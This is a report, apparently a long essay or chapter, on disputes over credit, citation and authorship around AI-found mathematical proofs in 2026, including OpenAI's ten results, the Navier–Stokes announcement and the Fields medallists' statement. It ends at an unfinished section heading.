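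Listing a thousand agents as authors would be pointless, since they are copies of the same model. But a single model name leaves out what each agent contributed. One agent may have found the lemma and another seen how to use it, after hundreds more had failed. The historian Peter Galison, whom Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner, described a similar problem in physics, where work spread over many computers came to function "more like a hive than a hierarchy". If the agents ran models from several companies, Anthropic's practice would produce several model names, and it is unclear which company would sign under OpenAI's practice.

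A log of the search would be more useful than any of these author lines. It would show what each agent received, how many agents failed and where the engineer intervened, which would also help to settle the engineer's own claim. Copying one prompt a thousand times takes almost no mathematical skill, but dividing the problem into parts and choosing which approaches to continue could be a substantial contribution.

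Suppose the mathematician who proved the lemma reads the finished paper and finds no reference to it. If the postdoc is listed as an author, the mathematician can write to the postdoc and ask for a correction. If the author line lists only a company or a model, the mathematician first has to find someone at the lab who understands the complaint and is allowed to change the paper.

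## The ten OpenAI results of August 2026 and the complaints about citation

On 1 August 2026, ten weeks after the unit-distance proof, OpenAI announced ten results, all from an internal version of Astra, which the company described as its next major model. Many of the complaints that followed were about earlier work that OpenAI had failed to credit. The omission was in the paper in one case and in the announcement in another.

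### What OpenAI released

| Problem | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A tighter upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially tighter upper limits on the size of error-correcting codes |
| Non-sofic groups | The first example of one |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof, using infinitely many different groups that all produce the same von Neumann algebra |
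| Arithmetic circuits | Higher minimum sizes for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum parallel repetition | A proof that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | A proof that finding even a roughly closest point of a lattice is NP-hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point |
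| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A proof that these numbers grow faster than exponentially for triangles (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal graph theory | Disproofs of two conjectures (Erdős problems 146 and 180) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that the proofs filled a single 249-page document. OpenAI employees prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the Lean repository's metadata give an elapsed time of one week.

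A second document, OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, describes how each proof was found, including approaches that failed. An AI model wrote it afterwards from the finished papers and the model's original reasoning, which OpenAI did not publish.

OpenAI put the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. This is the total for all ten results, or about $200 each. Readers disagreed about the cost, and Willison took OpenAI to mean just under $2,000 for each result. The company based the figure on the prices it charged customers for Sol, a model it had already released. The figure covers only the search for these solutions, not the training of Astra or the employees' work. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success but did not say how many, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate what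 it would cost to solve a problem chosen in advance.

### Sphere packing and the 2016 paper

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. The best arrangement is unknown in most dimensions, so mathematicians try to prove upper limits on the density. In 1978 Kabatianskii and Levenshtein proved a limit of about 2 to the power −0.599*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The first chapter of OpenAI's paper lowers this to about 2 to the power −0.604*d*, the first improvement in the exponent since 1978. The improvement grows with the dimension. If both formulas held exactly in 1,000 dimensions, the new limit would be about 40 times lower than the old one.

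The proof uses a method that Gorbachev and, independently, Cohn and Elkies developed in the early 2000s. A mathematician looks for a function of distance that is never positive beyond the minimum separation between the balls' centres. Its Fourier transform, which re-expresses the function as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. Any function that meets both conditions gives an upper limit on the density. In 2020 Cohn and four colleagues conjectured how good this limit could become as the dimension grows, and OpenAI's model proved them right.

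The model's main tool was the Mellin transform, which turns a function *f* of the distance *r* into a function *M* of a new variable *s*:

M(s) = ∫ f(r) r^(s − 1) dr, with *r* running from 0 to infinity.

If M̂ is the Mellin transform of the Fourier transform of *f*, then

M̂(s) = π^(d/2 − s) × Γ(s/2) / Γ((d − s)/2) × M(d − s),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Taking the Fourier transform therefore just swaps *s* with *d* − *s* and multiplies by a known factor. The model used this first to show that the method can never give a limit below a certain rate. It then modified the Mellin transform of a bell curve to build functions that reach that rate.

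In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected to this step. He was "deeply impressed" by the result but stopped reading the narration on its second page, where the Mellin transform appears directly after a failed approach. Miller thought OpenAI was presenting the transform as the model's first new idea. He and Henry Cohn had applied it to the same kind of function ten years earlier. Their paper was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" until OpenAI's release overtook it.

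The formula does appear, in slightly different notation, in Cohn and Miller's *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* (2016). OpenAI's original reference list left out this paper, although it included later work by both authors. But Cohn and Miller did not claim to have invented the formula. They called it a short calculation and referred readers to a textbook, and OpenAI's chapter likewise credited standard reference works. Cohn and Miller used the formula while studying the best functions in 8 and 24 dimensions, some of whose coefficients appeared to be simple fractions such as −27/10. OpenAI's model used it to find out what happens as the dimension grows without limit.

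Miller's contribution was therefore to apply a known tool to this problem, which deserved a citation. But Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* overstated that contribution by reporting that the proof's key argument first appeared in the 2016 paper.

### How the non-sofic proof joined two earlier results

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table. The permutations must multiply correctly at almost every point, and every operation except "do nothing" must move almost every point. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss soon asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody found a group that was not, and several conjectures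 about all groups were known to hold for sofic groups.

OpenAI's proof starts from two earlier theorems. The first, by Gábor Kun in 2016, concerns groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. When permutations of a finite set approximate such a group, they define a network in which each point is linked to the points where the permutations send it. Kun showed that this network can be split into separate expanders, which are networks whose parts are all well connected to one another, by changing a negligible share of its links.

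The second theorem, by Kun and Andreas Thom in 2019, applies when there is only one expander. Any finitely generated group that commutes with the rigid one must then be "locally embeddable into finite groups", or LEF, which means that every finite part of its multiplication table appears exactly, not just approximately, inside some finite group. The theorem fails with many expanders because the commuting group can move points from one expander to another.

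The Kun–Thom theorem requires a single expander, but Kun's theorem gives many. The model got around this by considering a rigid group *G* with a rigid subgroup Γ and a second subgroup *J* that commutes with Γ. Certain elements of *G* carry Γ into a copy of itself inside Γ, and one of them also carries *J* into Γ. This nesting makes it possible to match the expanders one to one and then isolate a single expander to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. If *G* were sofic, *J* would therefore have to be LEF.

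For *J*, the model then chose Thompson's group *V*, which is known not to be LEF. It found *V* inside a rigid group of matrices with entries from the binary Leavitt algebra, so the matrix group cannot be sofic.

Thom, who works at the Dresden University of Technology, explained the new ideas on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. He called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", Scientific American reported. In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Francesco Fournier-Facio (2026) tested which parts of the proof mattered by building a different non-sofic group without the Leavitt algebra. He kept only the criterion linking *G* and *J*, and otherwise used facts he had known before the announcement. In his view, experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion but might never have thought to state it. There are countless possible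 ways to strengthen that paper's results, most of them false or useless, and a model has the time to try many.

Researchers built on the criterion quickly. Fournier-Facio, of the University of Cambridge, posted a first version of his note on the evening of the announcement, and Kun and Thom had a more robust construction on arXiv by 7 August. Their construction drew on a theorem by Thom and another colleague that had been circulating for a month, so people were still making progress in the area when OpenAI announced its result.

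### The "no progress" claim

The announcement originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio objected that the non-sofic proof "crucially builds on" the 2016 and 2019 papers. OpenAI removed the claim on 3 August, and the announcement now describes each problem as "long-standing" and open.

The original wording was more accurate for some problems than for others. It was fair for sphere packing, because the exponent had not changed since 1978. Quantum parallel repetition was borderline, because Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form of the theorem in 2016. For non-sofic groups, OpenAI could have argued that "the main result" meant an actual example, which nobody had found. On that reading, though, nobody makes progress on a yes-or-no question until somebody answers it. Most people would have wrongly taken the wording to mean that the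 field had been stuck.

The paper was much better on this point. The abstract of the original chapter on non-sofic groups says that the proof starts from results by Kun and by Kun and Thom. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Kun works, pointed out on 4 August that the manuscript named both as its main inputs. OpenAI told Scientific American that it planned "small updates" to the paper that week. A reference in Thom's *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) shows that OpenAI updated the chapter on 6 August. The chapter's title changed from "A Counterexample to the Soficity Conjecture" to "Nonsofic groups exist".

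Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". His explanation fits the non-sofic case well, but not the sphere-packing case, where the paper itself omitted the reference. It also does little to excuse the company. When a university's press office exaggerates, the professor can publicly disagree, but here OpenAI was the only named author of both the paper and the announcement.

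### The misconduct charge and independent rediscovery

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. A spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians".

Nothing Miller published shows that the omission was deliberate. He also called it systematic, which two pages of one document cannot establish. But Melanie Matchett Wood had found missing references in the unit-distance paper in May, and the First Proof referees had found uncited borrowing by other AI systems in June. OpenAI therefore had good reason to search the literature carefully before August.

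Miller assumed that the 2016 paper had been in the training data, and asked what else could explain the similarity. A textbook formula could explain it, since anyone studying functions of distance and their Fourier transforms might try the Mellin transform. The model may have arrived at the transform without drawing on Cohn and Miller.

Independent rediscovery would answer a charge of plagiarism but would not excuse the missing citation, since mathematicians are expected to credit whoever published an idea first, even if they later found it themselves. OpenAI would also struggle to show that the rediscovery was independent. As Wood pointed out in May, nobody can assume a model reached an idea without knowing the earlier work, and the narration is only a later reconstruction.

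OpenAI should have cited Cohn and Miller's paper, which applied the same transform to the same functions and which a simple web search found. No author can cite everyone who has used a standard tool such as the Fourier transform, but this overlap was much more specific. The evidence supports a charge of carelessness, but not of misconduct.

OpenAI also made the omission hard to report. Miller found no contact address on the release and tried other ways of reaching the company, but had received no reply by 16 August. The first version of Fournier-Facio's own note was missing citations too, but two colleagues wrote to him to point them out. He added in the published version that such corrections are possible only when a paper names its author and gives an email address.

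### Thom's private chats

Thom raised a different problem, which a literature search could not have solved. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on expander matching, the gap that OpenAI's proof closed. Shortly after the announcement, he emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could have accessed them while it worked on the proof. Sellke answered in one line that this had not happened.

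Thom made the exchange public in September, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). By then he considered the answer unjustifiably broad and dishonest, because it dealt only with direct access to the chats. He had not turned off the setting that allows training on his conversations until 29 June, and the change did not affect earlier conversations. He was also surprised that Astra had used his approach, since most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games.

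Thom did not claim to have proof, and asked only that OpenAI disclose the basis for its denial. The similarity alone is weak evidence, because any specialist might try to close the obvious gap left by the two published theorems. OpenAI's one-line denial is also weak evidence, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. If his conversations did contribute, OpenAI would owe credit for unpublished work, which the American Mathematical Society's guidelines also cover.

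### Henry Yuen's account

In a parallel repetition problem, two cooperating players who cannot communicate answer questions from a referee. If they can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning many games played at once ought to shrink quickly. Ran Raz proved that it falls exponentially for ordinary players. In 2016, Yuen proved only a slower, polynomial decline for players who share entangled quantum particles. Yuen had always meant to return to the exponential version.

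Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* on 2 August that Lijie Chen had sent him and a few others a write-up "a couple days ago", but he had been too busy to read it before OpenAI published. He was pleased that the proof began where his own paper had ended, but criticised the writing for spending pages on routine preparation and then introducing the crucial step in the fourth section as if it were obvious. Yuen assumed that the Lean proof was correct, but it didn't help him understand why the approach worked or what else it might prove.

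He partly blamed himself for not looking sooner, but nobody can expect a researcher to set other work aside and understand a new proof within two days. The nine reviewers of the unit-distance proof probably had up to two weeks for a much shorter argument. Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the non-sofic chapter only on 31 July, the day before the release. With another week, he could have objected to the "no progress" claim before it was public, and Yuen could have asked for a clearer explanation.

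### The rerun with Claude Fable

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave the same ten problems to his company's model Claude Fable and reported within 24 hours that it had solved five of them: Connes's rigidity conjecture, arithmetic circuits, quantum parallel repetition, the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's conjecture. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his posts. Alpöge said that the model had worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access, and that he had taken care not to leak any information. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture.

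The different arguments make it unlikely that Fable was repeating OpenAI's proofs. The matching argument is relevant to Miller's complaint because it suggests that two models can reach the same idea without either copying the other. Both may still have got the idea from the same earlier papers.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, said the rerun showed that OpenAI had misled people by announcing the results without a control group. The announcement did not claim that only Astra could solve these problems, but many readers drew that conclusion, and the rerun showed that they were wrong about half of the list. The rerun did not weaken the theorems, and a second proof of a result is welcome.

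The comparison between the models was not fair either. OpenAI had tried an unknown number of problems and published ten successes. Alpöge started from those ten, so he already knew that each was within reach of an AI system. Mowshowitz compared this to computer security, where a weaker model can often find a flaw once somebody has pointed it to the right piece of code. The five remaining problems also do not prove that Astra was better, since Alpöge was reporting on a single day's work.

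A proper comparison would have given Astra and an older model the same full list of problems, including the ones Astra failed to solve, with the same prompts and budget. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should at least have tried this with Sol. Yuen came closest to an earlier test when he gave the quantum problem to GPT-5.5 a month before the announcement and saw little progress. That was one informal attempt, and he did not say how long he let the model work.

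## The Navier–Stokes announcement and researchers working on the same problem

On 8 September 2026, five weeks after the ten results, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The company had started work a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that somebody else had solved two of the problems. The rumour was about two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's software while working on a closely related result, which they had not yet published.

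### What the proof shows

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of a small piece of fluid on the left and the forces on it on the right. The second means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

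Viscosity smooths out differences in speed, but the term (u · ∇)u, which represents the fluid carrying its own motion along, can concentrate them. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth motion always stays smooth or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blowup.

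A proof of any one of four statements would settle Clay's official version of the problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid that starts smooth and has no outside force acting on it stays smooth forever. Under C and D, some combination of a smooth start and a smooth force leads to a breakdown. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its energy remains finite until the singularity forms.

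You can write down any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the outside force *f*, but *f* normally blows up too. For *f* to stay smooth, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must all grow without limit and yet cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth remainder. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. Its energy can stay finite because the fast-moving region shrinks. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the kinetic energy in the region halves.

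Scientific American pointed out that many experts leave the force out when they state the problem. The proof resolves the question as Clay wrote it, but does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without the force. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity marks the point where the equations stop describing it.

OpenAI also published a Lean version of the proof, which GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that anyone can run the check, though mathematicians still have to confirm that the code states Clay's problem correctly.

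### How OpenAI found it

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing the rumour, its researchers assigned teams of agents running that model to every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some teams received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

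The researchers also assigned easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on it and found a blowup with no outside force. This result persuaded the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so they moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

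The Navier–Stokes work used roughly 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). By comparison, the company had put the cost of the search for all ten of August's proofs at about $2,000. OpenAI was also more open about its attempts this time. Readers can tell that it tried all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. This does not give a fair failure rate, because the researchers took agents off the other five and did not name all of the remaining problems.

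Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, had privately described the proof as requiring "very little human input". He later said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed to the mathematics. But his phrase undersells the human work, because people chose the problems, recognised that the Euler proof was a stepping stone and decided where to send the agents. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), Dan Roberts, another OpenAI researcher, compared the team to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The author line again named only the company, although the paper acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had worked together, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) observed.

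### What the other mathematicians had, and what OpenAI knew

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had rerun OpenAI's ten problems in August. They had proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, and had similar results for two related systems. They believed they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it in Lean.

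Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with rough forces. He and Alpöge used several companies' language models to extend that work to smooth forces. OpenAI's proof also relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

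Most of what happened next comes from the participants, so the table shows whose account each entry relies on.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain the forced Euler result; they verify it in Lean a week later | Buckmaster |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and starts its effort | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge have work they will post soon; the reply asks for details and offers computing power | Buckmaster |
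| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check, contacts the pair about a joint release and learns that their result is for Euler | Both sides |
| 7 September | The pair publish their results, and Buckmaster posts a statement about OpenAI just before midnight in New York | Buckmaster; Scientific American |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Both sides |

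The pair had published nothing before 7 September, so OpenAI had no paper of theirs to read or cite when it began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company had tried to solve a Millennium problem because it heard that Anthropic's models had solved one and was "curious if ours could do it too". The rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved one.

In a section of its announcement headed "Concurrent work", OpenAI acknowledged the rumour, recognised the pair's priority for forced Euler, and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI wrote that it had contacted the pair after finishing the proof and offered to release the results together.

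That section leaves out the exchange of 3 September. If Buckmaster's account is right, someone at OpenAI knew two days before the agents finished that he and Alpöge had a result coming. Buckmaster did not say what the result was, and put off a conversation until the following week. He had good reason to be careful with a competitor, but because of his caution OpenAI could not tell whether the two efforts overlapped. The company could still have waited for that conversation before announcing anything. Waiting would have delayed the announcement by a few days at most, and OpenAI did not want the prize.

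### The offers of credit

In his first message to Alpöge on 6 September, Bubeck promised that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to him and Buckmaster. Bubeck still thought the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. He learned otherwise on a call with Buckmaster, and they discussed having Buckmaster write up OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster described this as an offer of sole authorship, with an acknowledgement that OpenAI's model had solved the problem, while Bubeck described it as lead authorship of a rewrite. Buckmaster declined, and also turned down a plan for the two sides to post their results a day apart.

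Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree most sharply about Alpöge's authorship. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Bubeck replied that he had never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. By his account, he said only that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because a competitor's employee should not be an author of OpenAI's proof. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* presents both accounts. They are compatible if both men meant the Navier–Stokes paper, but nobody independent has examined the calls and messages.

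The two sides also describe the pair's collaboration differently. Buckmaster said it was purely personal and involved neither employer. Bubeck said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Both accounts may be right, since an employee can use company tools on a private project.

Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck accepts that he made a remark about Buckmaster's career, but says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press and withdrew the remark on the spot. He has apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words". Altman said that Bubeck and his colleagues had acted with integrity throughout, but he was relying on what his own team had told him.

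The offer conflicted with OpenAI's refusal, on 1 August, to claim human authorship for AI-generated proofs. Buckmaster had neither found nor seen the Navier–Stokes proof. He could have taken credit for the exposition if he had rewritten it, but the "academic accolades" would have gone far beyond that. Altman also said that OpenAI had offered to suggest that the pair receive the Clay prize, for a theorem they had not proved. The published announcement tried to give credit in a better way, by recognising the pair's priority on Euler and citing the work that both teams had built on.

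### Whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI's model

Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on them, and said he did not get an answer. He added that he was not accusing anyone of using the drafts.

OpenAI denied that anyone had accessed the pair's data to solve the problem, but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents had no live access to the web. These statements address whether anyone read the drafts, or the agents found them, during the search. They leave open the possibility that the pair's work affected the new model's training. The dates also allow for this, because the pair had their Euler proof nearly two weeks before OpenAI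 began training the model.

According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but personal account holders have to opt out. TNW therefore wanted to know which products and plans the pair had used, whether OpenAI could have trained on their data, and whether it would release the agents' logs.

Buckmaster was suspicious partly because of the method. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to solve the Clay problem with a smooth outside force, and he did not think a model would find that approach within days from the problem statement alone. However, Clay's statements C and D allow a force, and OpenAI says its researchers had assigned them to separate groups of agents. With thousands of agents, the company could try unpopular approaches as well as popular ones, so the choice of method may have an ordinary explanation.

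OpenAI wrote that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's. But at a press briefing that day, Bubeck said that the company's Euler proof used totally different means, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, Scientific American reported. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers could explain that similarity, so it is weak evidence that the drafts leaked. Andreas Thom had asked OpenAI much the same question about his chats on non-sofic groups, and the company responded with a flat denial. The admission in September was more candid, but researchers still can't tell whether a model learned something from their unpublished work.

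### What the Clay rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept entries for its prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* set three conditions before it will consider a solution:

1. a qualifying outlet must have published it;
2. at least two years must have passed since then;
3. mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

The proof therefore cannot win the prize before September 2028, and if OpenAI's website does not count as a qualifying outlet, the two-year wait has not started. None of the three conditions depends on whether a person or a machine found the proof. The Lean code should help with general acceptance, but the wait also gives specialists time to understand the argument and trace its sources. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

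### Two cryptography proofs on the same day

Earlier in 2026, two groups had solved the same problem in unclonable encryption within hours of each other, without a dispute. Unclonable encryption relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. A sender encrypts a message so that someone who intercepts it cannot split it into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. Existing methods were either inefficient or needed extra assumptions to be secure, and nobody knew whether an efficient method could be secure without those assumptions.

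Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the question at the same institute that month. Ragavan gave the question to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, let the model run for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used the same model inside a system built at UCLA to propose and criticise solutions. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper to arXiv at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later.

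Neither paper was public when Yao-Ting Lin, a friend of Ragavan's and a student of Ananth's, noticed the overlap and put them in touch. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, they discussed merging the papers for a conference. Both papers list only people as authors and credit the model with the main ideas. Ananth and Sahai state that they take responsibility for their claims. Nobody treated the three hours as deciding who deserved credit.

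It was easier to be generous here than in the Navier–Stokes case. Both groups used a publicly available model, had comparable results, and depended on colleagues in the same small field for their reputations. Neither operated the software the other had used. Buckmaster and Alpöge, by contrast, were dealing with a company that had supplied one of their tools and could put 10,000 agents on the next problem.

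The authors worked independently of each other, but the same model supplied the ideas for both proofs, so the proofs were not fully independent. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered having seen the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, without proving the stronger security. Broadbent said it felt as if the field had handed the model the problem "on a silver platter", and worried that this was the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students.

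### What it costs to come second

The best-known measurement of how much being "scooped", or beaten to a result, harms researchers comes from biology. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit a protein's structure before publishing a paper about it. Deposits normally stay confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had separately finished the same structure before either knew the other's result. They then compared the scooped teams with the teams that beat them.

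The losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish, 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and received about 20% fewer citations. They still got about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger penalty.

The harm in mathematics is probably greater than these numbers indicate. A second measurement of a protein makes the first more trustworthy, but a second proof of a theorem that Lean has already checked adds little unless it contains a new idea. The study also compared only academic teams that had finished, so it left out people who abandoned a project because they expected a much larger competitor to get there first.

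Some journals protect authors whose competitors publish first. PLOS Biology gives them six months after the competing paper appears to submit their own, and does not use the earlier paper as grounds to reject theirs for lack of novelty. This gives a team time to write its paper properly. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had wanted several more weeks to do so, and he apologised for the poor quality of the Euler paper, which they had rushed out under pressure.

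But a policy like this would not have helped with Navier–Stokes. The pair were first to publish forced Euler, but they lost the chance to take the next step themselves. A journal can't preserve a team's chance to prove a theorem. Only the competitor can, by holding back or offering to work together, and OpenAI made its offer after it had finished.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. theHigherGeometer (2026) listed them on Mastodon, from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. They include Martin Hairer, one of the organisers of First Proof, and Terence Tao. Tao invited others to add their names, and more than 7,200 people had done so by 16 September.

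Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* recalled that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before. He had since come to think that companies cared more about the race for powerful AI than about its value to society. The medallists wrote the statement within a week. According to KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), Tao conceded that this left no time for the kind of consultation behind the Leiden Declaration.

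The medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be valuable partly because whoever solved it normally had to find a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified that idea until students could learn it, sometimes decades later. A company competing to solve as many problems as possible can succeed without producing any of that understanding.

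According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the medallists also complain that rushed announcements leave too little time to write a proper paper, work out which methods are new and cite earlier research, and so raise serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. They say that even a correct and original idea from a model needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it with the rest of the subject. They also worry about students, who develop their abilities by working on problems.

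The complaint about haste is the easiest to support. OpenAI published three days after its agents finished, and its rumoured competitors published papers that they themselves were unhappy with. This complaint also leads to the statement's clearest request, that companies take the time to write, explain and cite before they announce. Later that month, mathematicians wrote guidelines for the labs on how to do this. The claim that a flood of proofs will leave the field with fewer ideas is a prediction, and several mathematicians questioned the reasoning behind it.

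Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. He refused to sign mainly because the medallists treat understanding as the goal and solving problems as the means. Many mathematicians, including Gowers, treat solving problems as the goal, and he did not want to call their attitude wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to its models but had never paid him.

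Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind was more dismissive. His reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) compares solving hard problems to finding longitude at sea, a once-prized skill that satellite navigation has made unnecessary. The comparison works only if people want the answer and don't care how they get it. That was true of sailors, but the medallists say that mathematicians want to understand. Nguyen's better argument is that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested, and that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any one person to absorb.

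M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich who wrote the other reply, agreed that understanding matters most but blamed mathematicians as well as companies. Departments count papers, journals compete for results, and postdocs depend on their publication lists. Doğan argued that the field has rewarded output for decades and should not be surprised when machines turn out to be good at producing it. He thought 25 Fields medallists had wasted a chance to demand different rewards. The economist Joshua Gans was also sceptical. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) compared the insights people gain while working on a problem to the books they used to discover by browsing library shelves, a pleasure most readers gave up once they could search online.

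A week after the statement, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, published *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) as a guest post on Tao's blog. He proposed that universities and other institutions give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. This resembles Gowers's earlier suggestion that most of the credit for an AI proof should go to the person who makes it understandable. Sanderson's proposal would give Yuen or Thom a reason to spend months explaining a proof that a model had found first, provided that hiring committees counted the work.

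## The mathematicians' guidelines for releasing AI-generated results, September 2026

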